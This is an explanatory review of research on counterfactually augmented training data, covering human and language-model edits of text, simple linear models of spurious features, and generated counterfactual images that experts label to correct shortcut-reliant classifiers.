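A single edit is weak evidence about which words matter, because it identifies one set of changes that is enough to reverse the label but not every word that bears on it. The final data contain only one revision of each review. In the example with 20 changed words, choosing the other editor's version would have left 12 of those words unchanged, and they would have appeared under both labels, like the word "sports". A second loan officer who labels the same application either confirms or contradicts the first, but a second editor mostly adds information.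 Keeping both revisions would therefore have been more useful than choosing between them, and the workers had already written both.

### Why the edits help

The 2021 paper explains the results with a small statistical model. Let x₁ be a causal feature, such as how favourable the opinion words are, and x₂ a spurious one, such as genre. A common cause z links the two, and the label y depends only on x₁. In the simplest version, all coefficients are 1:

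x₁ = z + u₁,  x₂ = z + u₂,  y = x₁ + u₃,

where z and the u terms are independent random quantities with variance 1. A linear regression of y on both features gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0, so the spurious feature does no harm. Now suppose that the learner sees x₁ only through measurement error with variance s. The weights become

w₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s) and w₂ = s / (3 + 2s).

With s = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and with s = 3 both are one third. The spurious feature gets a weight because it helps the learner guess the true value of x₁. Kaushik and colleagues argue that something similar happens with text, because a network trained on limited data represents words imperfectly even though the words themselves aren't noisy. If so, it makes sense that BERT, which has better representations, lost the least accuracy on the revised reviews.

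An editor changes x₁ and leaves the spurious feature x₂ alone, which breaks the link through z. x₂ then carries no information about x₁ or the label, and its weight drops to 0 however large the measurement error is. The paper also considers the opposite causal direction, in which the writer's opinion causes the words. A model would then use both features even if it measured them perfectly. Under this assumption, the editor produces the review the same writer would have written if they had held the opposite opinion, which also breaks the link.

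The account leads to a test. Measurement error in x₁ makes the learner rely more on x₂, and error in x₂ has the opposite effect. (With s = 1, giving x₂ an error of variance 3 cuts its weight from 0.2 to 0.07.) If the words that editors changed behave like x₁ and the rest behave like x₂, then replacing the edited words in the training reviews with random words should be especially harmful on outside data. Replacing the unedited words should do less harm there, or even help. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on reviews damaged in these two ways and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

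| Words replaced in training | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edited words | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All unedited words | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

On Yelp, losing the edited words was far worse for both models than losing the unedited ones, even though most words in a review are unedited, so the second row damages much more of the text. Only the SVM improved after losing the unedited words. For BERT, those words were less important on outside data but still useful.

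The corresponding result for sentence pairs is harder to interpret. Noise in the words that people had marked as relevant lowered BERT's score on other data by 21.3 to 31.5 points, and noise in the remaining words lowered it by 2.3 to 5.5 points. But the researchers had selected pairs with at least ten marked words, so in many pairs noise in the marked words destroyed more of the text.

When a program used a network's attention weights or gradients to choose the "relevant" words, the pattern did not appear. This suggests that the editors contributed something the trained network could not. The authors call their analysis speculative and acknowledge that real text differs from a model with two neat features.

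### Marking a direction instead of writing a new example

Rewriting takes minutes per example, so a quicker form of annotation would be useful. Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations*, let a person draw an arrow from a data point towards the region where its label would change. Let f(x) be the model's probability for the point's current class and d the arrow. The quantity

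d · ∇f(x)

is the rate at which this probability changes as the point moves along the arrow. It ought to be negative, and training adds a penalty whenever it is positive. The user sees the points on a flat plot, watches the model's boundary move during training and adds arrows where the boundary looks wrong. The paper demonstrates the interface with nine points but reports no systematic trial.

*Counterfactual Gradient Alignment* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the penalty. On a standard problem with two interlocking half-moons, a model trained on six labelled points was 77.3% accurate. Arrows raised accuracy to as much as 86.3%, almost the same as doubling the number of points (86.6%). On sorting news articles by topic, arrows raised accuracy from 30.2% to as much as 48.7% with 50 training articles, and from 69.1% to 77.8% with 500. But with 500 film reviews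 for training, the same penalty lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 67.6%.

A program computed each of these arrows from an existing pair, pointing from the original to its counterfactual version. For the film reviews, it used the edits collected in 2019. A person probably couldn't choose the right direction among word vectors with 50 dimensions, so for text the method needs the same edits as before and only changes how training uses them. The ordinary model in the news experiment wasn't trained on the edited articles, so the comparison doesn't show whether using arrows is better than adding those articles to the training data.

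The penalty is also a weak way to remove a spurious feature. In the loan example, an arrow from a refused applicant towards a higher income requires the model's approval score to rise with income, but the score may still rise with age. Erskine and colleagues compare the penalty with an older one, which measures the angle between the arrow and the direction in which the model's output changes fastest. The older penalty would therefore count a dependence on age as an error. It did slightly better than ordinary training on the 500 film reviews (75.8%), but it failed almost completely when only half of them had arrows.

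### People who alter their own decisions

Crowd workers can revise a film review because most readers agree on what praise looks like. An expert's judgement is more personal, and Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, tried to capture it with edits. Their 44 participants were university students or employees, not pilots. In each case, an aircraft was approaching bad weather, and the participant chose between staying on course, taking one of two sideways detours and flying over it. The instructions let participants decide how to weigh fuel against distance from the storm.

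Each participant first decided 130 ordinary cases. In another 20, they chose the best and second-best options, then changed one feature so that the second-best became preferable. The program learned from 150 ordinary decisions for half of the participants, and from the 130 ordinary decisions and the 20 altered cases for the other half. It then predicted what each person would choose in 20 new cases.

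The edits did not help overall. The program correctly predicted 71.8% of choices in the group without altered cases and 58.9% in the group with them. Everyone had made the edits, so the researchers could also train both kinds of model for each person, which removes differences between the groups. In that comparison, the gap shrank to 67.5% without altered cases and 63.6% with them, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

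Some people's edits improved their models, and these edits tended to be small. The larger the average distance between a participant's first choice and the altered second choice, the less the model gained (r = −0.34). A small edit puts the new case close to the point where the person's preference switches, which is the point the program has to find. However, the correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation between participants. The distance also depends on how different the two options were before the edit. And people who make small, careful changes may simply be more consistent, which would make their edits easier for any program to use well. A trial that randomly assigned people to make small or large changes could separate these explanations.

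### Language models as editors

By 2021, programs could reverse the opinion in a review, but not well enough to be useful for training. Kaushik and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the original reviews plus the output of four such programs, then tested them on three outside sources. In 40 of the 48 comparisons, adding machine-edited reviews led to lower accuracy than adding the same number of original reviews. Adding human-edited reviews led to higher accuracy than either in all cases.

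Large language models have since taken over much of the writing. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also drops the rule against unnecessary changes. Its language model breaks a text into short statements, changes the ones that determine the label and writes a new text from the result. To decide which words to change, the method lists the words that matter most to the predictions of each of several classifiers. Words on most of the lists count as relevant, and words on only a few count as spurious. This could go wrong when all the classifiers have learned the same shortcut from the same data, because the spurious word would then be on every list. Engineers can add known spurious words by hand, which is much the same job as the auditor's in the credit procedure.

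The human edits from 2019 now serve as a test set. On the revised film reviews, Jin and colleagues' method raised a BERT model's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2%. But the BERT model in the 2019 experiments scored 82.2% on such reviews after training on only 1,707 originals, so much of this improvement may be due to a weak starting point. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively check whether their language model's rewrites were accurate.

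*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) directly compares human and machine edits. In the paper's method, a language model edits a text, a classifier checks whether its own prediction has changed, and the language model tries again if it hasn't. Training on human edits raised accuracy on revised film reviews from 50.1% to 91.3%, and training on machine edits raised it to as much as 90.9%. For sentence pairs with a revised hypothesis, training on human edits raised accuracy from 33.9% to 57.0%, while training on the best machine edits, which came from a simpler method without retries, raised it to only 37.6%. Wang and colleagues describe the human advantage as marginal, which is true of the reviews but not of the sentence pairs. The machine editor was a small open model, OLMo2-7B, and a stronger one might do better.

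Their check is not enough for correcting a model, because it shows that the classifier's output has changed but not that the right label has. The age-only loan model changes its decision when an applicant's age changes, so an edit to the age would pass the check. If the bank then added that case to the training data with the new label, it would strengthen the dependence on age that it wanted to remove. Someone has to confirm the label independently of the model being corrected. In Wang and colleagues' user study, three participants rated how complete, satisfying and feasible the edits to ten news articles were, but they did not confirm the labels.

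A second language model can judge the edits, but the results depend on which model is used. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared 15 judge models on the output of five generators and ran a user study with 90 people. The most reliable judges were independent of the generator and had not been fine-tuned for the task. Even so, judges and people could disagree widely. For one set of edited news articles from that study, Erskine and colleagues report that people found 86.7% of the edits had changed the topic as intended, while a machine judge accepted only 42.2%. For another set, the two rates were close, at 63.6% and 64.4%, which means that more than a third of those edits had failed. *Truth or Twist?* concludes that a fully automated process may not be adequate and that people may still need to intervene.

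## What goes wrong when the edits miss features that matter

Suppose a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". To change the label to contradiction, an editor replaces "eating" with "drinking". Every other word now appears once under each label, so a model that only counts words gives weight only to the verb. If another hypothesis mentions three children instead of two, the model will miss the contradiction.

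Joshi and He (2022) use this example in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* to explain why training on edits had given mixed results on out-of-distribution data. In the film reviews, reversing the opinion while leaving the word "sports" unchanged made the word useless to the model, as intended. The number of children becomes useless in the same way, although it matters.

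### A causal feature that nobody edits

Joshi and He work this out in a small linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and each example has three features:

x₁ = m₁y + u₁,  x₂ = m₂y + u₂,  x₃ = y + u₃.

The u terms are independent noise with variance 1. Both x₁ and x₂ are causal features, and m₁² + m₂² = 1. The third feature, x₃, is spurious. (In the paper each feature can be a list of numbers, but single numbers give the same results.)

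A linear regression on the original data gives the features weights of m₁/3, m₂/3 and 1/3. x₃ gets a nonzero weight because it behaves just like a causal feature in these data. The best model that doesn't use x₃ has weights of m₁/2, m₂/2 and 0.

An edit shifts the causal features and reverses the label. If an example is labelled +1, the editor subtracts 2m₁ from x₁ and 2m₂ from x₂. If it is labelled −1, the editor adds these amounts. On average, the edited features then match those of an original example with the new label, but x₃ does not change. Among examples labelled −1, x₃ averages −1 in the originals and +1 in the edited copies, because the copies were made from examples labelled +1. Over the whole training set, x₃ therefore averages 0 under both labels, and the regression gives it no weight. The causal features get weights of exactly m₁/2 and m₂/2.

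If the editor changes only x₁, then x₂ also averages 0 under both labels and gets no weight. The weights are m₁/(1 + m₁²), 0 and 0, and nothing in the training data shows that x₂ matters and x₃ doesn't.

The same could happen with loans if the right decision depended on debts as well as income. If editors always turned refusals into approvals by raising the income, heavy debts would appear equally often under both labels, and the model would learn to ignore them. Sen and colleagues' credit procedure avoids this problem because it replaces the applicant's age and leaves the debts alone. The labeller still refuses heavily indebted applicants, so the model can still learn that debts matter. However, any spurious feature the auditor overlooks, such as postcode, also keeps its relation to the label. Each method therefore works fully only if people identify every feature of the type it edits, whether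 causal or spurious.

### When incomplete edits are worse than none

Ignoring x₂ makes the model worse and ignoring x₃ makes it better, so incomplete edits can help or hurt overall. To compare these effects, Joshi and He use test data in which x₃ is pure noise. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and that of the best model that ignores x₃. Let a be m₁², the edited feature's share of the causal signal (for lists of numbers, the squared norm of the edited features' mean). Without edits, the error is 1/6. According to their Proposition 1, incomplete edits increase this error if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

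A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives a threshold of 1/2. After incomplete edits, the difference between the two outputs is (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)/2 − m₁x₁/(1 + a). Squaring and averaging gives

1/2 + a/(1 + a) − E[(m₁x₁ + m₂x₂) · m₁x₁]/(1 + a).

The expectation in the last term includes the average product of x₁ and x₂, which the proof in the paper's appendix sets to zero. The two features are independent among examples with the same label, but not across all examples, because both tend to be high when the label is +1 and low when it is −1. Their average product is m₁m₂, as the paper's own covariance matrix for the causal features implies. Putting it back changes the last term from a to 2a/(1 + a), and the error becomes

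(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

which is larger than 1/6 exactly when a is below 1/2.

| Training data | Error, direct calculation | Error, printed formula | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76% |
| Incomplete edits, a = 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69% |
| Incomplete edits, a = 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 78% |
| Incomplete edits, a = 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.144 | 81% |
| Complete edits | 0 | 0 | 84% |

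As a check that doesn't use squared error, the last column gives the share of test examples for which the model's output has the right sign. This share also falls below the no-edit level when a is below 1/2. The mistake in the appendix makes edits look harmful when a is between 0.5 and 0.767, where they help, but it doesn't change the conclusion that covering too few causal features can be worse than not editing at all.

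The threshold also depends on how the spurious relation fails in the new setting, so the same incomplete edits can appear to succeed on one test and fail on another. If x₃ were correlated with the wrong label instead of being noise, the model trained without edits would get 50% of labels right, and the model with a = 0.25 would get 69%. If the relation held as before, the model trained without edits would get 92% right.

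### Training on one kind of edit

Nobody can list the causal features of a sentence the way they can list the variables in a linear model, so Joshi and He sorted the edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected into six grammatical types: adding or removing a negation, changing a number or quantity, replacing a few words with others of the same part of speech, inserting words, deleting words, and replacing a short phrase. These types are only a rough substitute for causal features, since replacing "boy" with "girl" and replacing "swimming" with "running" count as the same type but change different facts.

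They trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT with more pretraining, on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 with a single type of edit. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary pairs from SNLI, the source of the originals. The table shows accuracy on test sets that each combine the originals with one type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
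|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions did best on edits of the same type. In 11 of the 15 comparisons on other types, training on the edited data gave lower accuracy than training on ordinary data. Phrase replacements transferred better, perhaps because the category is broad enough to include many of the other edits.

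The harm is less general than this table suggests. Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the training data, and the average accuracy of the ordinary-data model fell on every test set. Edited data then did worse than ordinary data in only 4 of the 15 comparisons, all with models trained on insertions. The largest loss was on negation, where models trained on insertions scored 57.8% and those trained on ordinary data scored 66.8%, but that test set has only 80 examples.

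Models trained only on edits did no better than guessing on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, so Joshi and He put 683 edited questions into a training set of 9,427. In 10 of 12 cases, training with one type of edit gave higher accuracy on the other types than training on a set of the same size without edits. In the other two, training with negations lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by between two and three percentage points.

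The proportion of edited data probably explains much of this contrast. When the researchers trained on 7,000 sentence pairs, only 10% of them edited, no model scored more than 1.5 points below the model trained on ordinary data on any type. One reason, in the linear model, is that an unedited causal feature keeps 80% of its covariance with the label when one example in ten is an edited copy. But a spurious feature also keeps 80%, so diluting the edits reduces both their harm and their benefit.

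### More types, more data and better models

If missing types cause the problem, adding types should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs, half of them edited. They started with insertions only, then added one type at a time and tested each model on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from a wider range of texts. Accuracy rose with the number of types, and the model trained on all of them did better than one trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. But insertions had transferred worst, so part of the rise may come from insertions making up less of the training set rather than from variety.

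Collecting more edits in the same way doesn't necessarily add variety. On sentence pairs, edited data was better than the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, ordinary data did better on MNLI. For the yes/no questions, edited data was about as good as ordinary data at around 1,000 examples. Performance on questions from another data set fell as the researchers added more edits. They suspect the models had overfitted to a few types of edit.

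Edits also helped less when the model had more pretraining. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited data and 59.7% with the same amount of ordinary data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that a better pretrained model can already learn from the few informative examples in ordinary data, so edits help it less.

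### Edits that create a shortcut

Besides missing features, editors can introduce a spurious relation, because the quickest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is often to insert "not". Most SNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were already contradictions before editing, and Joshi and He found that the share was even higher in the edited data.

A standard test of this weakness appends "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which adds a negation word without changing whether the hypothesis is true. RoBERTa's accuracy on this test was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on edited data. On real MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but doesn't contradict the premise, its accuracy was 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

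The edits strengthened another known shortcut. Entailment was already the most common label for pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, and the edits made it even more common. The effect on accuracy is unclear because models trained with and without the edits both scored below 10% on the relevant challenge set.

The linear model can represent such habits as edits that shift x₃ along with the causal features. Asking editors for minimal changes does not prevent these habits, since inserting "not" is about as small as an edit can be.

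### The same amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already reported similar failures in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa separately on three sets: the 1,700 original sentence pairs, those pairs plus their edited versions (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary pairs. On MNLI, the model trained with edits did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On the negation test, it did worse than both.

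Huang and colleagues also counted the different four-word sequences in each set. The originals contained 21,500, the edited set 42,500 and the ordinary set of the same size 60,200. An edited example repeats most of its original, so it gives the model less new language than a fresh example does. This could explain the result on MNLI, though a count of word sequences doesn't show which of them are relevant to the label.

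Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, found the same weakness on the negation test. RoBERTa scored 52.5% with ordinary data and 45.8% with edits, and BERT scored 41.0% and 35.4%. All three groups used the edits collected in 2019, so their agreement makes it fairly certain that those edits strengthened the negation shortcut, but is weaker evidence about edits collected in other ways.

### What an edit costs

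If an edit is cheaper than a new example, a fair comparison would hold the budget fixed, not the number of examples. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) made this fixed-budget comparison for yes/no questions. Workers changed a question by up to four words to reverse its answer, and other workers checked the results. If a new question costs 1 and an edit costs r, a new question with three edits costs 1 + 3r. A budget of 1,500 then buys a total of 1,500 questions, including the edited ones, at r = 1, about 2,140 at r = 0.6 and 3,000 at r = 1/3.

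Edits were the better use of the money when an edit cost at most about 0.6 times as much as a new question. At that ratio, training on edits improved accuracy by about 9% on questions that experts had altered and by 4.5% on questions from another data set. When the two cost the same, edits did about as well as new questions on most of the tests. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question. They didn't know what a new BoolQ question had cost, so they assumed a typical price of $0.60, which gives a ratio of one third.

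In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) timed professional annotators who wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, either from scratch or by editing supplied text. Both methods took three to four minutes per premise. Joshi and He cite this as evidence that edits aren't cheaper, but these annotators were not reversing the label of a finished example, and they could delete the supplied text and start again. Reading the premise and thinking of a suitable hypothesis may take most of the time either way, whereas a worker who edits a yes/no question starts with a question whose answer is known.

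Editing also affected negation differently in that study. When annotators began from a copy of the premise for all three labels, the link between negation words and contradiction largely disappeared, so this shortcut depends on how the editing is set up. Removing it wasn't enough to make the edited data transfer better to other language tasks than hypotheses written from scratch.

### Looser edits

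One remedy is to stop requiring minimal edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write a new sentence that expresses the opposite opinion but still mentions the original's main concepts, such as a film's plot or source material. Much of the wording changes, so the opinion can depend on more than a few swapped adjectives.

With 8,173 original sentences and 2,203 altered ones from each source, a RoBERTa classifier had these accuracies on outside data:

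| Altered sentences | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Minimal edits by program (antonyms) | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Loose rewrites by program | 78.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| Minimal edits by people | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

The loose rewrites were better than the automatic minimal edits, but they did not consistently beat the human ones. When Howard and colleagues compared looser and closer versions of their own rewrites, the closer ones did better on Twitter and Amazon and about equally well on Yelp. They conclude that the best distance from the original is between that of a minimal edit and that of an unrelated sentence.

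The labels can also be wrong. In a check of 50 rewrites from a closer version of the method, only about half reversed the opinion, but all 50 had the reversed label in the training data. Gains from such data may come as much from more varied language as from the reversal. Training on the same rewrites with labels corrected by people would show how much each contributes.

### Many types of edit, with people labelling a tenth

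Joshi and He suggested that programs could generate varied edits and people could label them. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduced the human work further in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*. Their generator makes eight types of change: the six above, plus restructuring and shuffling a sentence. A change may or may not reverse the label. Changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great" reverses it without adding a negative word.

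The program picks 100 of 1,000 altered sentences for people to label, favouring those a classifier is uncertain about. A second classifier learns from these 100 how labels change, then labels the remaining 900. Its inputs are the original sentence and its label, the altered sentence, and the main classifier's predictions for both sentences. The main classifier then trains on all 1,000. In tests on film-review sentences and on detecting duplicate questions, this worked about as well as having people label everything.

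The researchers then withheld one type of change at a time, which tests whether variety in the other types makes up for a missing one. The figures are error rates on altered film-review sentences:

| Withheld type | No altered sentences | All eight types | Withheld from the labelling classifier | Withheld altogether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 11.2% |
| Quantity | 18.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 13.0% |
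| Phrase replaced | 20.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| Insertion | 17.5% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.0% |

The labelling classifier worked well on types of change for which it had seen no human labels, so people don't have to label every type, but the generator has to produce every type. When a type was withheld altogether, errors were two and a half to almost ten times as common as with all eight. They were still well below the rate without any altered sentences, so seven types of change help with the eighth. This is more encouraging than the experiments with a single type, but the eight types were chosen in advance, and a change outside the list could be harder than any of them.

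On Amazon reviews, the method cut the error rate from 20.0% to 12.9%, and on Yelp reviews from 15.7% to 10.4%. No model in this comparison received 1,000 extra ordinary sentences instead of the altered ones, so the results don't address Huang and colleagues' objection.

### Making the model use the unedited features

Another remedy keeps the edits but changes the training. Qiu and colleagues add a *contrastive loss*, which trains the network to give similar internal representations to examples with the same label and dissimilar ones to examples with different labels. An original differs from its edited version only in the edited words. But the network must also separate the original from every other example in the batch that has a different label, and those differ from it in many features, so relying on the edited words alone is no longer enough.

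On sentence pairs, RoBERTa's average accuracy across five outside tests was 64.7% when trained on ordinary data, 63.8% when trained on edited data, and 66.8% when trained on edited data with the extra loss. On the negation test, adding the loss to training on edited data raised accuracy from 45.8% to 55.2%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary data. Much of this gain doesn't require edits, since ordinary data with a similar loss reached 65.9% on average and 56.9% on negation. The edits mattered more with BERT, which scored 52.4% when trained on ordinary data, with or without such a loss, and 55.6% when trained on edited data with the extra loss.

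Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of edited versions per original with a third network, T5. Average accuracy on the outside tests rose from 58.6% with one edited version to 64.5% with four, compared with 61.2% for 20,000 ordinary pairs. They credit the variety of the edits, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, so this experiment, unlike the one with a fixed 1,400 examples, doesn't separate variety from quantity. The advantage over the ordinary pairs comes almost entirely from one test, on word overlap. On the other four tests, accuracy with the two training sets differed by at most 1.5 points.

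### Evidence from newer models

The networks in these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and no published study appears to have repeated the withheld-type test on a current large language model. Recent work mostly uses such models to write the edits. For example, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that training on edits by a language model generally made classifiers more robust across languages on SIB200, a topic-classification data set, when tested on human-annotated counterfactuals. Such an overall score can rise even if the edits have kept the model from learning some causal feature.

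The answer format also limits the evidence. *COFFEQA* (2026), which applies counterfactuals to question answering, notes that an earlier method for training small models on a large model's edits was tested mainly on natural language inference, which has a fixed set of labels. When answers are open-ended, an edit can change the right answer in many ways, and it is harder to say which types of change a training set should cover.

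Even a stronger editor may also have blind spots because of how engineers choose the edits. *SALAD* (2025) prompts a language model to edit words from certain parts of speech, selected by how much they affect accuracy. If the accuracy check misses numbers, for instance, the prompt won't direct the model to edit them, however well it writes. The edits for sentence pairs only swap entailment and contradiction, leaving out the neutral label.

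## Images: an expert labels altered pictures generated from the model

Any list of edits written in advance can miss the feature that a model wrongly relies on. For images, researchers have tried using the model itself to generate the altered pictures instead. A program searches for a change that flips the model's answer, and an expert labels the result. This only works if the expert can recognise what the picture shows. An early attempt to have people label computed images failed because they could not recognise them.

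### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

A learner can gain a lot from creating its own inputs when a computer supplies the labels. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang tried to recover artificial networks from labelled inputs. Standard training on ready-made examples reached 97% accuracy within a day on a network with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units. With 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, 150 hours of computing produced networks that fitted only 90% of the training data. Baum had proved that a method using queries could efficiently learn networks with up to four hidden units, and in tests it learned far more complicated functions. The target network supplied the labels, so they were always right.

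The method failed in a 1992 test on handwritten digits when people did the labelling. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and report that people answered very inconsistently. They add that psychologists find this normal, since people seldom agree even with themselves about exactly where a concept ends. They proposed letting the labeller answer "I don't know" and accepting any classification of those cases. They proved that some kinds of logical formula remain learnable with a limited number of such answers.

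The 1992 algorithm searched for the boundary of people's own concept, where their judgement is least reliable. Correcting a model requires pictures near the model's boundary, which can be far from the people's. A classifier that relies on blue backgrounds may mislabel a photograph of a sea turtle on sand, but a marine biologist could easily label it. The worse the model's mistake, the easier the picture is for the expert to label. As training corrects the model, its boundary moves closer to the expert's, and the pictures become harder to label.

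### Changes that people can see

A program can flip a model's answer by adjusting the pixels directly. Write f(x) for the probability that the model assigns to the new class for picture x. The gradient ∇f(x) gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise this probability fastest, and the program can keep moving the picture in that direction until the answer flips. The result is often an *adversarial example*, which looks the same as the original to a person but gets a different answer from the model. An expert who compares the two pictures can't tell what the model reacted to.

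Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, avoid this problem with a *generative model*, a network g that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture g(z). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) The program adjusts z instead of the pixels. If J is the matrix of derivatives of g, a small step of size η changes the picture by roughly

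η J Jᵀ ∇f(x)

instead of η ∇f(x). The factor J Jᵀ weakens pixel patterns that the generator hardly ever produces and lets through visible changes, such as a different hair colour.

Bender and colleagues continue the search after the model's answer changes, until the model is 80% confident in the new class, because a picture exactly on the decision boundary does little to move that boundary. If the search went much further, the altered picture might have little in common with the original.

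### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

The full procedure is called *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* because it transfers a labeller's knowledge to the model through altered pictures. Each round has four steps:

1. For each picture in a sample, a program generates a realistic altered version to which the model gives a different answer.
2. A labeller compares the two pictures and decides whether the causal feature has changed.
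3. If it has, the altered picture is a *true counterfactual* and gets the new class as its label. If it hasn't, the picture is a *false counterfactual* and keeps the old label.
4. The program adds the pictures to the training data and retrains the model.

The next round starts from the retrained model, so the altered pictures change as the model does. In Sen and colleagues' credit procedure, the auditor has to name a suspect feature. Nobody has to do that here, but the labeller still has to recognise the causal feature.

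False counterfactuals also avoid the main danger of incomplete text edits, which is that they could make a model ignore causal features the editors overlooked. A false counterfactual changes the spurious feature while keeping the causal feature and the label the same, so it weakens the spurious feature's link to the label but not the causal feature's.

Descriptions of step 4 differ. In the 2023 paper, both the text and the pseudocode add every altered picture with its appropriate label. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, a larger study from 2025, the text also adds every altered picture, but the pseudocode adds only the false counterfactuals. The rule for that paper's automatic labeller matches the pseudocode, since it discards every picture on which the labeller and the model agree.

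The difference could matter if the generator changes too much at once. Suppose it turns a sea turtle in blue water into a tortoise on sand. The animal has changed, so this is a true counterfactual, but it is also an ordinary picture of a tortoise, and adding it would strengthen the link between background and class. But a true counterfactual showing a tortoise in blue water would help, and the expert has already labelled it.

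### Follicles that differ in size

The method grew out of work with the chemical company BASF on testing whether chemicals harm reproduction. The test compares the ovaries of rats whose mothers received the chemical with those of rats whose mothers didn't. Trained staff have to count the *follicles* (the structures that contain egg cells) on images of tissue slices, which takes a long time. A *primordial* follicle has one flat layer of *granulosa cells* around the egg cell, and a *growing* follicle has at least one further layer.

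Growing follicles also tend to be bigger, but size doesn't define the class. The 2025 data set contains 1,507 pictures:

| Follicle | Pictures | Share | Answer based on size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, primordial | 776 | 51.5% | right |
| Big, growing | 459 | 30.5% | right |
| Big, primordial | 155 | 10.3% | wrong |
| Small, growing | 117 | 7.8% | wrong |

A model that uses only size therefore classifies 82% of these pictures correctly. If a chemical changed the size of follicles without changing their stage, the model's counts would be wrong in the very comparison the laboratory needs them for.

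Bender and colleagues started with a detection model that had scored well in testing. They first used heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that support each decision. These showed that the model wasn't relying on the granulosa layers, as the researchers had expected it to, but didn't show what it relied on instead. A heatmap marks places in a picture, so it can't show whether a model relies on size. The researchers then trained a second classifier on cut-out follicles, with everything outside a circle blacked out, and used it to generate altered pictures. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the program enlarged it without adding cells. This demonstrates reliance on size only in the second classifier, and the black surround may have made size easier to pick up.

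An expert who sees an enlarged follicle with one layer of cells keeps the label "primordial". Suppose the program made one enlarged version of each of the 776 small primordial follicles and one shrunken version of each of the 459 big growing ones. Size alone would then give the right label for only 45% of the expanded data set, while the number of layers would still give it for every picture.

In the 2023 experiment, the researchers ran three rounds with 100 altered pictures each and labelled the pictures themselves. Before the labelling, the program changed only the size of growing follicles when it turned them into primordial ones. Afterwards, it tried to remove their granulosa cells. The researchers reported no accuracy figures for this case because they had no data in which follicle type was not linked to size.

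### Deciding when to stop

Ordinary validation can't show which round produced the best model. If the validation pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, size predicts the class in both, and a model loses accuracy on them when it stops using size. Bender and colleagues instead measure *feedback accuracy*, the share of altered validation pictures that the labeller accepts as true counterfactuals:

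feedback accuracy = accepted pictures / all altered pictures judged.

If the labeller accepts 30 of 100 pictures before training, 80 after the second round and 74 after the third, the procedure returns the model from the second round.

They tested feedback accuracy on photographs of faces in which brightness perfectly predicted whether the person was blond. During training, feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on data without this link, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. In a test on images of colorectal tissue, feedback accuracy and true accuracy peaked in the same round.

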